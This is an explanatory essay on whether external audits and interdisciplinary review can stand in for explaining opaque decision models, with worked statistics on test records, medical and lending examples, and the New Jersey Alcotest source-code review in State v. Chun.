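# External audits and interdisciplinary review as substitutes for explaining opaque models

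## Opaque models, audits and kinds of access

An opaque model is a computer model whose individual outputs people cannot account for in terms they understand. Such models produce risk scores for judges, alarms for hospital wards, and lists of claimants for welfare offices to investigate. Critics of these systems have usually asked for an explanation, meaning an account of why the model gave a particular output or of how it works in general. In an external audit, people who neither built the system nor run it examine it against stated criteria and report whether it meets them. The German Marshall Fund's policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes audits as a possible substitute for explanation. Auditors investigate the system themselves instead of relying on its developers to explain or disclose, and can then give assurance that it is accurate or lawful. The paper also warns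 that a poor audit can excuse the harms it was meant to catch. What outsiders must check before anyone may use an opaque model depends largely on why it is opaque.

### Sources of opacity

In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a company treats its model as a trade secret or a tax authority hides its fraud profile so that evaders cannot learn to avoid it. The second is the reader's lack of technical skill, since most defendants and patients could not understand a program even if it were published. The third is complexity. A model may combine thousands of inputs in ways that don't match human reasoning, so that even its engineers cannot explain why one person scored high and another low.

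A single system often has all of these problems at once, but they need different remedies. Access can overcome secrecy. A court, for example, can issue a protective order that lets experts see secret material if they don't disclose it. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, proposed something similar as general policy. He weighed the risks to privacy, the risk of gaming and the loss of competitive advantage, and concluded that oversight bodies should see everything and the public normally should not. Where the problem is a lack of skill, experts can supply it. Neither access nor expertise removes complexity, because an expert auditor with full access can understand the model only as well as its builders do. An audit of a complex model therefore consists largely of measuring what it does.

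Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think organisations overstate this last difficulty. They point out that an organisation chooses how complex its model will be, and that a simpler one often performs almost as well. Even when the model can't be understood, its owner can disclose its training objective and training data. Their argument is strongest for scores built from a few dozen facts about a person, where a short formula is a real alternative. It is weaker for models that handle images or free text, where no simple model performs comparably. In either case, the model is too complex to explain partly because someone chose it, and an auditor can ask for the reasons behind that choice.

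*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a model's predictions from the opacity of the learning process that produced the model. Someone may know every line of the training program and still be unable to say why it produced this model rather than another.

### Code, data, weights and settings

Suppose a welfare office writes a program by hand to apply the rule that a household with an income below 20,000 receives a supplement of 100 a month for each child. The rule, including both numbers, is written in the source code, the program's human-readable instructions. A reader who knows the programming language can work out on paper what any household will get and compare the result with the statute.

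To build a learned model, programmers write training code that adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a collection of past cases, called training data, as closely as possible. The weights determine the model's behaviour, although no programmer wrote them. Whoever deploys the model then adds deployment settings, such as the score above which an alarm sounds.

Suppose a lender has a training program that reads records of old loans, each listing the borrower's income and whether the borrower repaid. The program tries income cut-offs of 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 and keeps the one that would have misclassified the fewest of these loans. Two branches run the program, each on its own four records.

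| Branch | Borrower earning 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | Cut-off chosen | New applicant earning 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | defaulted | defaulted | repaid | repaid | 25,000 | approved |
| South | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted | repaid | 35,000 | refused |

Both branches used exactly the same program. Someone who studied only that program could not tell which branch would approve the applicant, because the program does not determine which cut-off each branch ended up with.

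Suppose the southern record is wrong because a clerk ticked the wrong box, and the borrower earning 30,000 had repaid in full. The program still does exactly what its author intended, and the southern branch still turns away good customers. De Laat points out that skewed data produce a skewed model, and gives the example of university admissions, where prejudice against women may have influenced the labels "fit" and "unfit" on the training records before any modelling began. Settings can also change a decision. If the northern manager requires a margin of 10,000 above the cut-off, the northern branch also refuses the applicant, with no change to code, data or weights.

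The toy case has a single weight, which anybody can understand, whereas a large neural network has billions, and hardly any of them corresponds to something like a minimum income. Training a network usually begins from random numbers, so the same code and data can produce different weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* lists such sensitivity to starting conditions, along with feedback and dependence on context, among the properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature. When Elon Musk promised to publish Twitter's ranking algorithm, critics replied that code alone would not make it accountable. The German Marshall Fund, which recounts the episode, adds that open code does not necessarily let others reproduce a system's results, let alone explain them.

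### Verification and validation

Engineers use the terms verification and validation for the two things that went right and wrong in the southern branch. Verification means checking that a program does what its specification says. Validation means checking that a system works well enough for its purpose, usually on cases with known answers. NASA's *SWE-141*, a handbook entry on independent software review, describes the contrast as building a system correctly versus building the right system. The current standard from the engineering institute IEEE (2025) likewise distinguishes conformity to requirements from fitness for the intended use.

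The lender's program passes verification because it finds the cut-off with the fewest mistakes on the records supplied, as its specification requires. The southern model fails validation when someone tests it on enough borrowers whose repayment is correctly recorded. For hand-written software, verification can provide much of the assurance needed, because the specification states the rule. Nobody has written down the rule that a learned model follows, so an auditor can verify the training procedure and the software around the model but needs validation to judge whether the model is any good.

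"Validation" and "verification" also have other uses. In machine learning, a "validation set" is the data developers use to compare candidate models before a final test on separate data. This comparison is part of building the model, not a check by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming any specific claim a company makes, such as how much computing power went into training.

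Validation gives statistics, which don't cover every case. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators (for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications), notes that only a test of every possible input would reveal a learning system's output in all circumstances, and that no real system permits such a test. The alternative is to test a sample of inputs, which can miss failures. If a model fails on one case in a hundred, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 randomly drawn tests without a failure, and about a 5% chance of getting through 300.

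The number of clean tests needed depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose the law forbids failure rates of 1% or more, and an auditor runs 100 tests and finds no failures. If the law presumes the model unsafe until its maker shows otherwise, this evidence is too weak to approve it, because a model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 100 tests more than a third of the time. But the model would be approved if the law presumed it safe, since the results give no grounds for rejecting it. Someone other than the statistician has to choose which presumption applies.

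### Forms of audit

An audit also needs criteria from outside the organisation being audited. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtain an outside assessment, but these assessments measure the company against its own goals. The German Marshall Fund cites a Google submission that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. The DRCF says an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice" without commonly agreed standards.

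The DRCF divides audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit looks at documents and procedures to find out who approved the system, what risks the organisation assessed beforehand, and how often staff overrule its recommendations. An empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. The news organisation ProPublica carried one out on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, by comparing its predictions with what defendants did over the following two years. A technical audit examines the source code, the training data, the objective the developers set for training, and the tests they ran along the way.

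The DRCF gives the example of a platform that uses a model to remove hate speech. Governance auditors would compare the platform's definition of hate speech with the legal one and find out which posts a human moderator sees before removal. Empirical auditors would set up simulated users, post harmful, harmless and ambiguous messages, and count the mistakes. Technical auditors would examine the model's training data. If the platform had a good policy but its model didn't follow it, only the simulated posts would reveal the problem. They would not generally reveal the cause, so the DRCF suggests that regulators might treat an empirical audit as a first step towards a technical one.

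Programmers can do little of this work alone. A lawyer has to judge whether the definition matches the statute, and moderators, or the people hate speech targets, know better than an engineer whether the test messages resemble real ones. Interdisciplinary review brings these people together with the technical experts.

Any audit applies to the system as it stood on certain dates. The DRCF notes that some companies retrain their models every week or even every day, and there is no guarantee that the old performance figures will still hold afterward. Other models retrain on each user's device, so two customers soon have different versions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

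### What the auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplies the usual terms for kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. At the lender's northern branch, a few trial applications on either side of 25,000 would be enough to reveal the whole model. Real models have many inputs. Fifty yes-or-no questions allow about a quadrillion different applicants, so the auditor has to guess which ones are worth trying.

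White-box access also lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and internal activity, train the model further and watch how it changes. At the southern branch, an auditor with this access would see the figure of 35,000 directly but could not tell that it rests on a clerk's mistake. Discovering the mistake requires outside-the-box access, which covers how people made and used the system: training code, data, documents, internal test results and conversations with staff. An auditor who could compare the loan records with the bank statements would find the wrong entry in minutes.

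Source code belongs in this last category, which may surprise readers used to ordinary software. The code shows how a learned model was made, while the weights are the model itself. A company can grant one kind of access without another, for example by handing over every document but withholding the weights, or the reverse. Between black-box and white-box access lie many partial arrangements, known as grey-box, in which the auditor sees some internal figures, such as the probabilities behind an output. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum, to be supplemented where necessary, while Casper and colleagues regard it as too little for a rigorous audit.

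### Who counts as independent

Spaceflight has an older and stricter standard of independence than the AI industry. NASA requires independent verification and validation for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than a billion dollars. The reviewers must not have helped develop the software. They answer to a separate chain of command and decide for themselves what to examine and how. The developers can't control the reviewers' budget, and even the appearance of a conflict of interest disqualifies a reviewer. The US National Academies describe the underlying idea as freedom to work without interference or restraint.

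Few audits of commercial models meet that standard. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the organisation, from external auditors in the narrow sense, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, whom it does not hire. The last two groups are both external in the broad sense, because they neither built the system nor run it, but hired auditors have an incentive to keep their client. To reduce that pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms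 to undergo yearly audits and bars an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

Auditors who are more independent of a company tend to have less access to its systems. A hired auditor gets access on the client's terms, while people the DRCF consulted said that academics and non-profit groups often cannot get access at all. Regulators and courts are the main exceptions, because the law lets them compel disclosure. Britain's competition authority, for example, can demand both data and code in an investigation.

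Even an independent audit may not compel a company to change. In 2020 Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at the firm Relman Colfax, delivered an 89-page audit that Facebook had commissioned. They called some of the company's decisions significant setbacks for civil rights. According to the German Marshall Fund, the auditors had shown the necessary independence. Facebook's chief operating officer thanked them and promised to put more of their proposals into practice, but warned that the company would not make every change they asked for.

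## The argument that tested reliability can replace explanation

An audit can stand in for an explanation only if a good test record is reason enough to rely on a model that nobody understands. The case for thinking so has four premises:

1. People may reasonably rely on something that works without knowing how it works.
2. Outsiders can find out how often an opaque model works by testing it.
3. What they find will also hold for the people on whom an organisation later uses the model.
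4. An explanation would not give those people anything they need that testing can't.

Most defenders of the argument write about medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues from cases like these that opaque models are less novel in medicine than critics suppose. Patients often differ from the volunteers in a drug trial, so doctors adjust treatments by judgment, and the basis for that judgment may be unclear. London contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who know the forces on a bridge so well that their explanation of a design is itself good evidence that the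 bridge will stand. Where knowledge of causes is as patchy as in medicine, he thinks evidence that something works has to come from testing.

He also thinks that trust in explanations has done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, and only a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers had to stop one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were developing more cancers and dying more often than those who took neither.

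Physics has a precedent too, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed to about thirty years ago, as Schliesser (2026) recalls in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*. Physicists used Monte Carlo simulations even when nobody could follow the computation in practice. These simulations estimate a quantity by repeating a calculation many times with random inputs. The precedent is imperfect because physicists usually knew which equations their simulation was meant to solve, whereas nobody wrote down the rule that a neural network follows.

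Aspirin is an imperfect precedent as well. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that its mechanism stays the same, while many models change as they take in new data. They add that aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature, whereas an algorithm's depends on people. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, a reply to London, object that drugs, unlike some models, don't make decisions. One smartphone app, for example, now screens diabetics for eye disease with hardly any human oversight. A good test record still has value, but a model may need retesting when a drug would not.

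### Computational reliabilism

According to reliabilism, a theory in epistemology, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A woman with good eyesight may justifiably believe that her bus is coming without knowing anything about the retina. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the idea to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor can justifiably believe a model's diagnosis if there is good evidence from outside the model that it is reliable.

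They call the sources of such evidence reliability indicators. Durán first developed the idea with Nico Formanek for computer simulations, and they named four indicators: verification and validation, robustness under changed assumptions, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that the list is open and that they have not ranked its items. They are willing to add uncertainty quantification, which measures the uncertainty in a model's outputs. Different indicators support different degrees of trust. This flexibility leaves an auditor without a threshold for how many tests, or how long a history, would justify using a model on patients.

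Durán and Jongsma argue that relying on explanations leads to a regress. Suppose a developer writes a second program to explain a skin-cancer model, and its output lists a mole's size, shape and colour as the factors the model used. The doctor now needs to know whether that list is accurate. But the second program is also an algorithm the doctor can't follow, so it would need its own explanation. Durán and Jongsma raise a similar objection to audits that consist of reading the code and following the algorithm's steps, which they consider unviable for AI systems.

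The regress proves less than Durán and Jongsma suggest. If testing can justify trust in an opaque model, it can also justify trust in an opaque explaining program, as long as someone tests how faithfully the program describes the model. The regress also doesn't apply to a model simple enough for people to read directly. Véliz and colleagues also noticed that Durán and Jongsma elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability can be established without it.

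### What a clean test record supports

How much testing is enough depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures. A model that fails on a share p of all cases has a (1 − p)^n chance of such a clean record. Setting this chance at 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A model that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of no failures in n tests.

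If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If hospitals use it on a million patients, the test results are compatible with up to 10,000 failures. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.01%, or 100 failures in a million patients. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests, each on a case with a known correct answer. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs about 475 tests to support a 1% bound.

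A model can realistically be expected to have a clean record only on failures that should almost never happen, such as a tenfold overdose of insulin. Diagnostic models and doctors both make ordinary mistakes, so it is more useful to compare their error rates. Lang, in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, cites a Google model for reading mammograms that missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than American radiologists.

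The bound holds only if the auditor draws the test cases independently from the population on which the organisation will use the model. Mayo (2022), in *The AI/ML Wars*, quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who championed judging models by their predictions and called a version of this condition the theory's one assumption. She also cites the economist Aris Spanos, who complains that modellers make the assumption without testing it.

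The assumption that test cases are independent and representative of future patients can easily be false. Ten scans of one patient are not ten independent tests. If 30,000 tests without a failure include only 300 patients with kidney disease, the upper bound on the failure rate for those patients is 1%, rather than the 0.01% calculated from all the tests. If the tests include no such patients, there is no bound for them at all. The model may also meet scans unlike any in the tests. If 5% of patients at the next hospital have scans from an older type of machine that was missing from the tests, and the model gets a fifth of these wrong, its failure rate there is at least 1%. That is a hundred times the overall bound, even if the bound was calculated correctly.

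*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that performed very well at first, but whose performance fell sharply when researchers validated it externally in a 2018 study. The model had been relying on traces that the X-ray machine left in the images. One machine was in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk, so the model rated most images from that machine as high-risk regardless of what they showed.

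*Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) compares validating a diagnostic model with using the law of gravity to discover a new planet. In both cases, researchers derive a pattern from one set of observations and test whether it holds in a new setting. A model tested only on records held back from the hospital that supplied its training data has barely been tested in a new setting.

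A model that tested well can also become less accurate over time. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a model correctly learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. Five years later the factory closes, and the model then overestimates the severity of these patients' tumours. Some of them have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to detect because nobody sees what would have happened without it. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the mistake.

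It also matters who chooses which results to report. A model that fails on 1.5% of cases has only about a 1% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set. If a developer tries twenty such models, each on 300 fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes every test is about one in five. Anyone who sees only that model's results will put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%, below the true rate of 1.5%. An outside auditor who holds the test cases and runs the tests once avoids this problem.

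### Price's three steps and shared oversight

The legal scholar Nicholson Price has proposed a scheme that addresses several of these weaknesses. According to a summary by the science news site TechNewsLit (2018), reviewers first check procedure, including the quality of the algorithm's training data. They then test its reliability on independent data, and finally report how well it performs on real cases once it is in use. Testing on independent data would have exposed the X-ray model's flaw. Reports from use could reveal many later changes, though perhaps not the closed factory, since they would not show which operations patients did not need.

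*Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) proposes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) share oversight of medical algorithms with doctors, hospitals and insurers. The FDA would make developers disclose how they built an algorithm, which data they used and, as far as anyone knows, how it works. It would pass this information to the other groups so they could make their own checks. Few doctors could evaluate an algorithm, but a body such as the American College of Radiology could publish guidelines on choosing one. Hospitals often decide which large systems to install, and insurers decide what to pay for. Price thinks that sharing oversight among groups with different incentives may also ease the worry that industry will capture the regulator.

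Price (2017) argues in *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine* that hospitals are badly placed to judge whether an opaque algorithm is accurate, but that the law could require them to check the developer's expertise and whether anyone independent has validated the algorithm. Without such a duty, hospitals may buy an algorithm before finding out whether it is accurate, as happened with a commercial sepsis alarm.

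Price's examples suggest that the market won't do this testing unaided. One study found that two-thirds of smartphone apps for calculating insulin doses risked giving a wrong dose. Laboratories ran more than 150,000 tests for a genetic variant that supposedly predicted how patients would respond to statins before anyone verified that it didn't. Price (2015) also observes in *Black-Box Medicine* that trade secrecy gives an algorithm's owner little or no incentive to prove that it is accurate.

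The last step, monitoring products after sale, is the most likely to fail. Price concedes that the FDA's monitoring has not worked especially well, because compliance is often voluntary and the agency lacks the resources to enforce it. He still prefers lighter checks before sale for most algorithms, because clinical trials are slow, costly and designed for products that don't change. London wants trials that compare a model with ordinary care before it is deployed. Unless monitoring improves, London's approach is safer for any model whose mistakes can kill, even though it delays some useful models.

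### Inscrutability as an excuse

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll rejects the excuse that some models are too inscrutable to document in this way. He argues that whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and must have had reasons. An auditor can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Developers who run a learning program on whatever data they have may be unable to answer, but Kroll blames them rather than the technology, and calls the use of such inadequate systems "malpractice".

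De Laat recalls that Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that people were treating software bugs as inevitable, which gave them an excuse to stop worrying about faulty programs.

Kroll prefers this kind of accountability to an explanation of every output. He wants builders to document their choices, test the system against its specification and real-world conditions, and make its results reproducible. In safety-critical fields such as aviation, builders already write assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. These practices explain why an organisation adopted a system, but not why the system ranked one patient below another.

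One of Kroll's own examples shows why that gap matters. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. The correlation may be strong, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. Kroll says reviewers should reject such a model, but to do so they have to know that it uses clothing, which they can't learn from an accuracy score.

### Interpretable models and the asthma pattern

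Cynthia Rudin, another computer scientist, would avoid the problem by using interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, for high-stakes decisions. Mayo reports that Rudin blames opaque models for wrongful denials of parole, bail decisions that released dangerous people, and declarations that heavily polluted air was safe to breathe. Rudin has suggested a mandate forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box anyway might be guilty of a kind of false advertising.

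Mayo doubts that complexity caused all of these failures, since several of the models seem to have been opaque only because their owners kept them secret. She also recalls a Duke University model that chose chemotherapy for breast cancer patients before anyone had properly validated it. She doesn't think it was a black box in the usual sense, so avoiding black boxes would not have prevented the harm.

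London objects instead that a less accurate model misses more disease, and he calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice". His objection doesn't apply to Rudin's mandate, which takes effect only when the simple model is just as accurate. How often such models exist is still disputed. Rudin thinks they are generally available, but they remain hard to find for images such as X-rays.

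A study of pneumonia gives a reason to want a readable model even when an opaque one scores better. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained on hospital records could learn that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors usually admitted asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients.

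Suppose that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die, and that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care but 20% without it. A model trained on records from a hospital that gives asthmatics intensive care will put their risk at 5%. An auditor who tests the model on more of the hospital's records will find that 5% of asthmatics died, as predicted. Records from another hospital will also confirm the figure if doctors there treat asthmatics the same way. But if the first hospital then uses the model to decide who can safely go home, it will send asthmatics home first, and 20% of them will die. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but more transparent model because they could see how asthma affected its predictions and correct that effect.

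London replies that the model correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who is likely to die given the usual care, and was wrong only when used to decide who needs care. He would have developers state which decision a model is for, validate it for that decision, and forbid other uses. This is sound advice, but somebody has to notice that the two questions differ. A trial could reveal the difference, but only by withholding care from some asthmatics. A programmer looking at the model might see nothing odd, but a lung specialist could spot the problem without a trial, either by seeing that the model treats asthma as protective or by asking how the patients in the records had been treated.

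Image models learn misleading patterns too. Yoon and colleagues retell a well-known case in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and *Big data, machine learning and artificial intelligence* describes one that treated a ruler beside a skin lesion as a sign of cancer. Unlike the asthma pattern, these patterns fail when someone tests a wolf on grass or a tumour without a ruler, but it is hard for an auditor to know which test to run. Researchers discovered the reliance on snow by using a program that showed which parts of an image the classifier used.

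### Whether explanations are themselves reliable

Such programs produce post hoc explanations, which approximate a model's behaviour without replacing the model. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in a Lancet journal in 2021 that patients should not depend on these explanations. Mayo quotes them as saying that the explanations "have no performance guarantees" and that hardly anyone tests them. They called for rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible. They compared opaque models with the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors trust because of randomised trials, although researchers still disagree about how it works. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing in *Science* the same year, called the apparent benefit of post hoc explanations "fool's gold" and wanted regulators to demand well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

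A bad explanation may be worse than none. Kroll notes that programs that explain outputs do so for wrong outputs as well as right ones, and that people already tend to believe machines too readily. A plausible explanation for a wrong diagnosis could make a doctor less likely to question it.

These criticisms weaken the demand that developers attach an explanation to an opaque model. They do not answer Rudin, who also tells developers to stop explaining black boxes, but wants them to use models that need no second program to explain them. The criticisms also leave room for using explanations as leads. An auditor who learns that a classifier may be relying on snow to identify wolves can test it with a photograph of a wolf on grass. Mayo suggests developing explanation methods to probe models and contest their decisions instead of inspiring trust in them.

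American law sometimes does the reverse, accepting an explanation in place of tests. Yoon and colleagues describe a 2016 statute that exempts some software for advising doctors from the rigorous testing that medical devices undergo, if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. If Ghassemi and colleagues are right, the exemption could reward a developer for supplying a convincing explanation that nobody has checked.

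### Justifying a system and justifying a decision

A hospital that adopts a model has to show that patients will on the whole do better with it than without it, which it can do through testing. But a doctor who acts on the model's output has to justify a decision about a particular patient, and Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for that. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a reliable cancer diagnosis, which may justify a doctor in believing that the patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy.

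When a model recommends a treatment, the recommendation can combine a prediction with a value judgment. Chemotherapy may extend a patient's life but cause her pain, so recommending it can involve a judgment about how much pain the extra time is worth. If the model is opaque, the patient cannot find out what that judgment is or whether she shares it. Measuring the model's error rate wouldn't help her, because a recommendation that is wrong by her standard may not count as an error by anyone else's.

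Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know the reasons for it, which a measure of overall reliability does not provide. If an audit shows that a lender's model is right about 99 applicants in 100, the lender may have a good reason to use it. But one applicant in 100 still has grounds for complaint, and the audit does not identify which one. An applicant whose file wrongly records a default can correct it only if she learns that the record counted against her.

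Recent replies add reasons that have little to do with errors. *Freedom under algorithms*, an article on algorithmic management, considers drivers for platforms such as Uber and Lyft, whose work depends on algorithms with unpredictable results. It argues that people who can't foresee how a system will respond lose some of their ability to choose, and that explainable AI can only partly solve this. *Lost in digitalization* disputes the comparison between opaque AI and poorly understood medical practice, which it calls the "proof is in the pudding" argument, and stresses that patients and practitioners want to know the rationale for a treatment.

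Institutions can meet part of this demand before they decide any case. *Research agenda for algorithmic fairness studies* links an institution's legitimacy to a convincing public account of its system's logic, and treats whether an individual accepts that logic as a further question. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* warns that officials may be unable to account for an opaque system, but argues that people overestimate the problem because many systems use readable models such as decision trees.

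Kroll opposes making an individual right to explanation the main remedy because it leaves out effects on groups. ProPublica's study of COMPAS found that the tool wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Each arrestee could have received a sensible-sounding explanation of their own score without anyone discovering this disparity. Finding it required counting many cases, though correcting a false record still requires information about the individual case.

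The need for reasons also depends on who is deciding about whom. A patient and her radiologist both want the right diagnosis, and she can refuse the treatment, but a defendant can't refuse a judge's decision and a welfare claimant may have no other income. The argument from aspirin is therefore strongest in medicine, where most of its defenders work, and weaker in courts and welfare offices.

Even in medicine, a model's reliability doesn't settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Yoon and colleagues compare two doctors who follow the same faulty recommendation, only one of whom could see the model's faulty reasoning. They argue that this doctor is more to blame, and so opacity shifts responsibility away from the doctor and towards the people who built and validated the model. They also describe a court case about a young woman who died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs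 that a program had recommended, although they were medically unsuitable for her. A medical expert testified that the doctor should have exercised independent judgment. The court initially ruled for the doctor and the software company because the expert didn't know enough about computer programming, but an appeals court overturned the ruling.

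## New Jersey's breath-test device: two firms read the same code

A breath-testing device is easier to audit than a cancer model because programmers write its rules by hand, and the main obstacle is the manufacturer's secrecy. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court removed that obstacle for the Alcotest 7110, a device made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics, and two software firms each read its code. Defendants in later disputes over DNA software have cited the case.

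A small difference in the device's reading could affect whether a driver was convicted and how long they lost their licence. In New Jersey a driver whose blood alcohol is 0.08% or more is guilty of drunk driving on that figure alone. At the time, a first offender lost their licence for three months if the figure was below 0.10%, and for seven to twelve months if it was 0.10% or above. Twenty defendants in Middlesex County challenged the device, and the court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence.

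### From a breath to a number

The driver blows into the device twice. Each breath enters a chamber where the device measures how much infrared energy the alcohol absorbs. A small part of the breath then goes to a fuel cell, where the alcohol reacts and produces electricity, giving a second measurement, so two breaths produce four readings. The program converts these to blood alcohol levels by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The true ratio varies between people, but the court accepted evidence that using 2,100 underestimates blood alcohol in the vast majority of them.

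The device first measures vapour from a solution with a known strength of 0.10%, and stops if the result is outside the range 0.095 to 0.105. If the four breath readings are close enough to their mean, it takes the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08. Otherwise, it requires a third breath.

Tests with known solutions are a form of black-box testing, and the justices saw considerable force in the argument that such tests are enough.

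### How the defendants got the code

Draeger at first refused to disclose the source code under any circumstances. King proposed a protective order and invited the company to join the case, but it declined. King could have held the refusal against the device, but he went ahead without the code, heard four months of evidence, and reported in February 2007 that the Alcotest was generally reliable.

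Draeger then asked to join the case after all, so that it could argue before the New Jersey Supreme Court. Once it had joined, the justices sent the case back for an analysis of the code, because they thought the defendants' constitutional rights justified going beyond black-box tests. Under the court's order setting the terms, *State v. Chun* (2007), an independent software house would receive the code and report within ninety days, at the defendants' expense. The firm could examine only whether the firmware, the software built into the device, reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

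The two sides could not agree on a firm, and King did not feel equipped to choose one, so the court let each side appoint its own at its own expense. The defendants chose Base One Technologies and Draeger chose SysTest Labs. The original plan called for one report from a firm acceptable to both sides. Instead, the two firms produced conflicting reports, and King needed ten more days of testimony to sort them out.

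### Thousands of potential errors

Base One wanted the police to stop using the Alcotest until someone had reviewed the software against an accepted standard and, if necessary, rewritten it. According to defence counsel's *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, a partisan account of both reviews, the firm found 19,400 potential errors. It also found no sign that the programmers had followed any recognised development standard, and concluded that the software would not meet US military or Federal Aviation Administration standards. *Software bugs may compromise breath test machine* (2009) reports that Base One's analyst John Wisniewski narrowed the list to 24 major defects, nine of which he thought affected results most.

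SysTest agreed that the code was complex, which it put down to the many versions the code had been through. But it found no evidence that anyone had meant the device to report "anything other than valid results". That finding addresses a suspicion of fraud but doesn't rule out honest mistakes. Defence counsel complained that SysTest had looked only for malicious code.

Base One's reviewers had used Lint, a program that scans code for constructions that often accompany mistakes. It produced three warnings for every five lines written in the programming language C. Such a checker might typically warn about a decimal number stored where only whole numbers fit. This would be serious for an alcohol reading and harmless for the width of a margin on the printout, but the checker gives the same warning for both. The number of warnings also depends on programming style and on how strictly the reviewer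 sets the checker, so it can be very large even for a program that never gives a wrong result. A program that always gives wrong results can produce few warnings, since a line that multiplies by 2,300 instead of 2,100 is still valid C.

In *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* (2009), the security specialist Bruce Schneier repeated the defence's findings and called the code terrible. Several of his readers objected that Lint is notorious for false alarms. Another argued that the prosecution has to remove doubt, and that nobody can quickly show that 19,400 warnings are all harmless. The blog post *code quality in critical systems* (2009) says that a large program is very unlikely to produce no warnings, but that its programmers should keep trying to eliminate them and reviewers are right to use such tools. Warnings are best treated as a list of places to check for errors. The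 justices wanted to know which warnings led to a wrong result, and found that most of Base One's criticisms were "stylistic, theoretical challenges".

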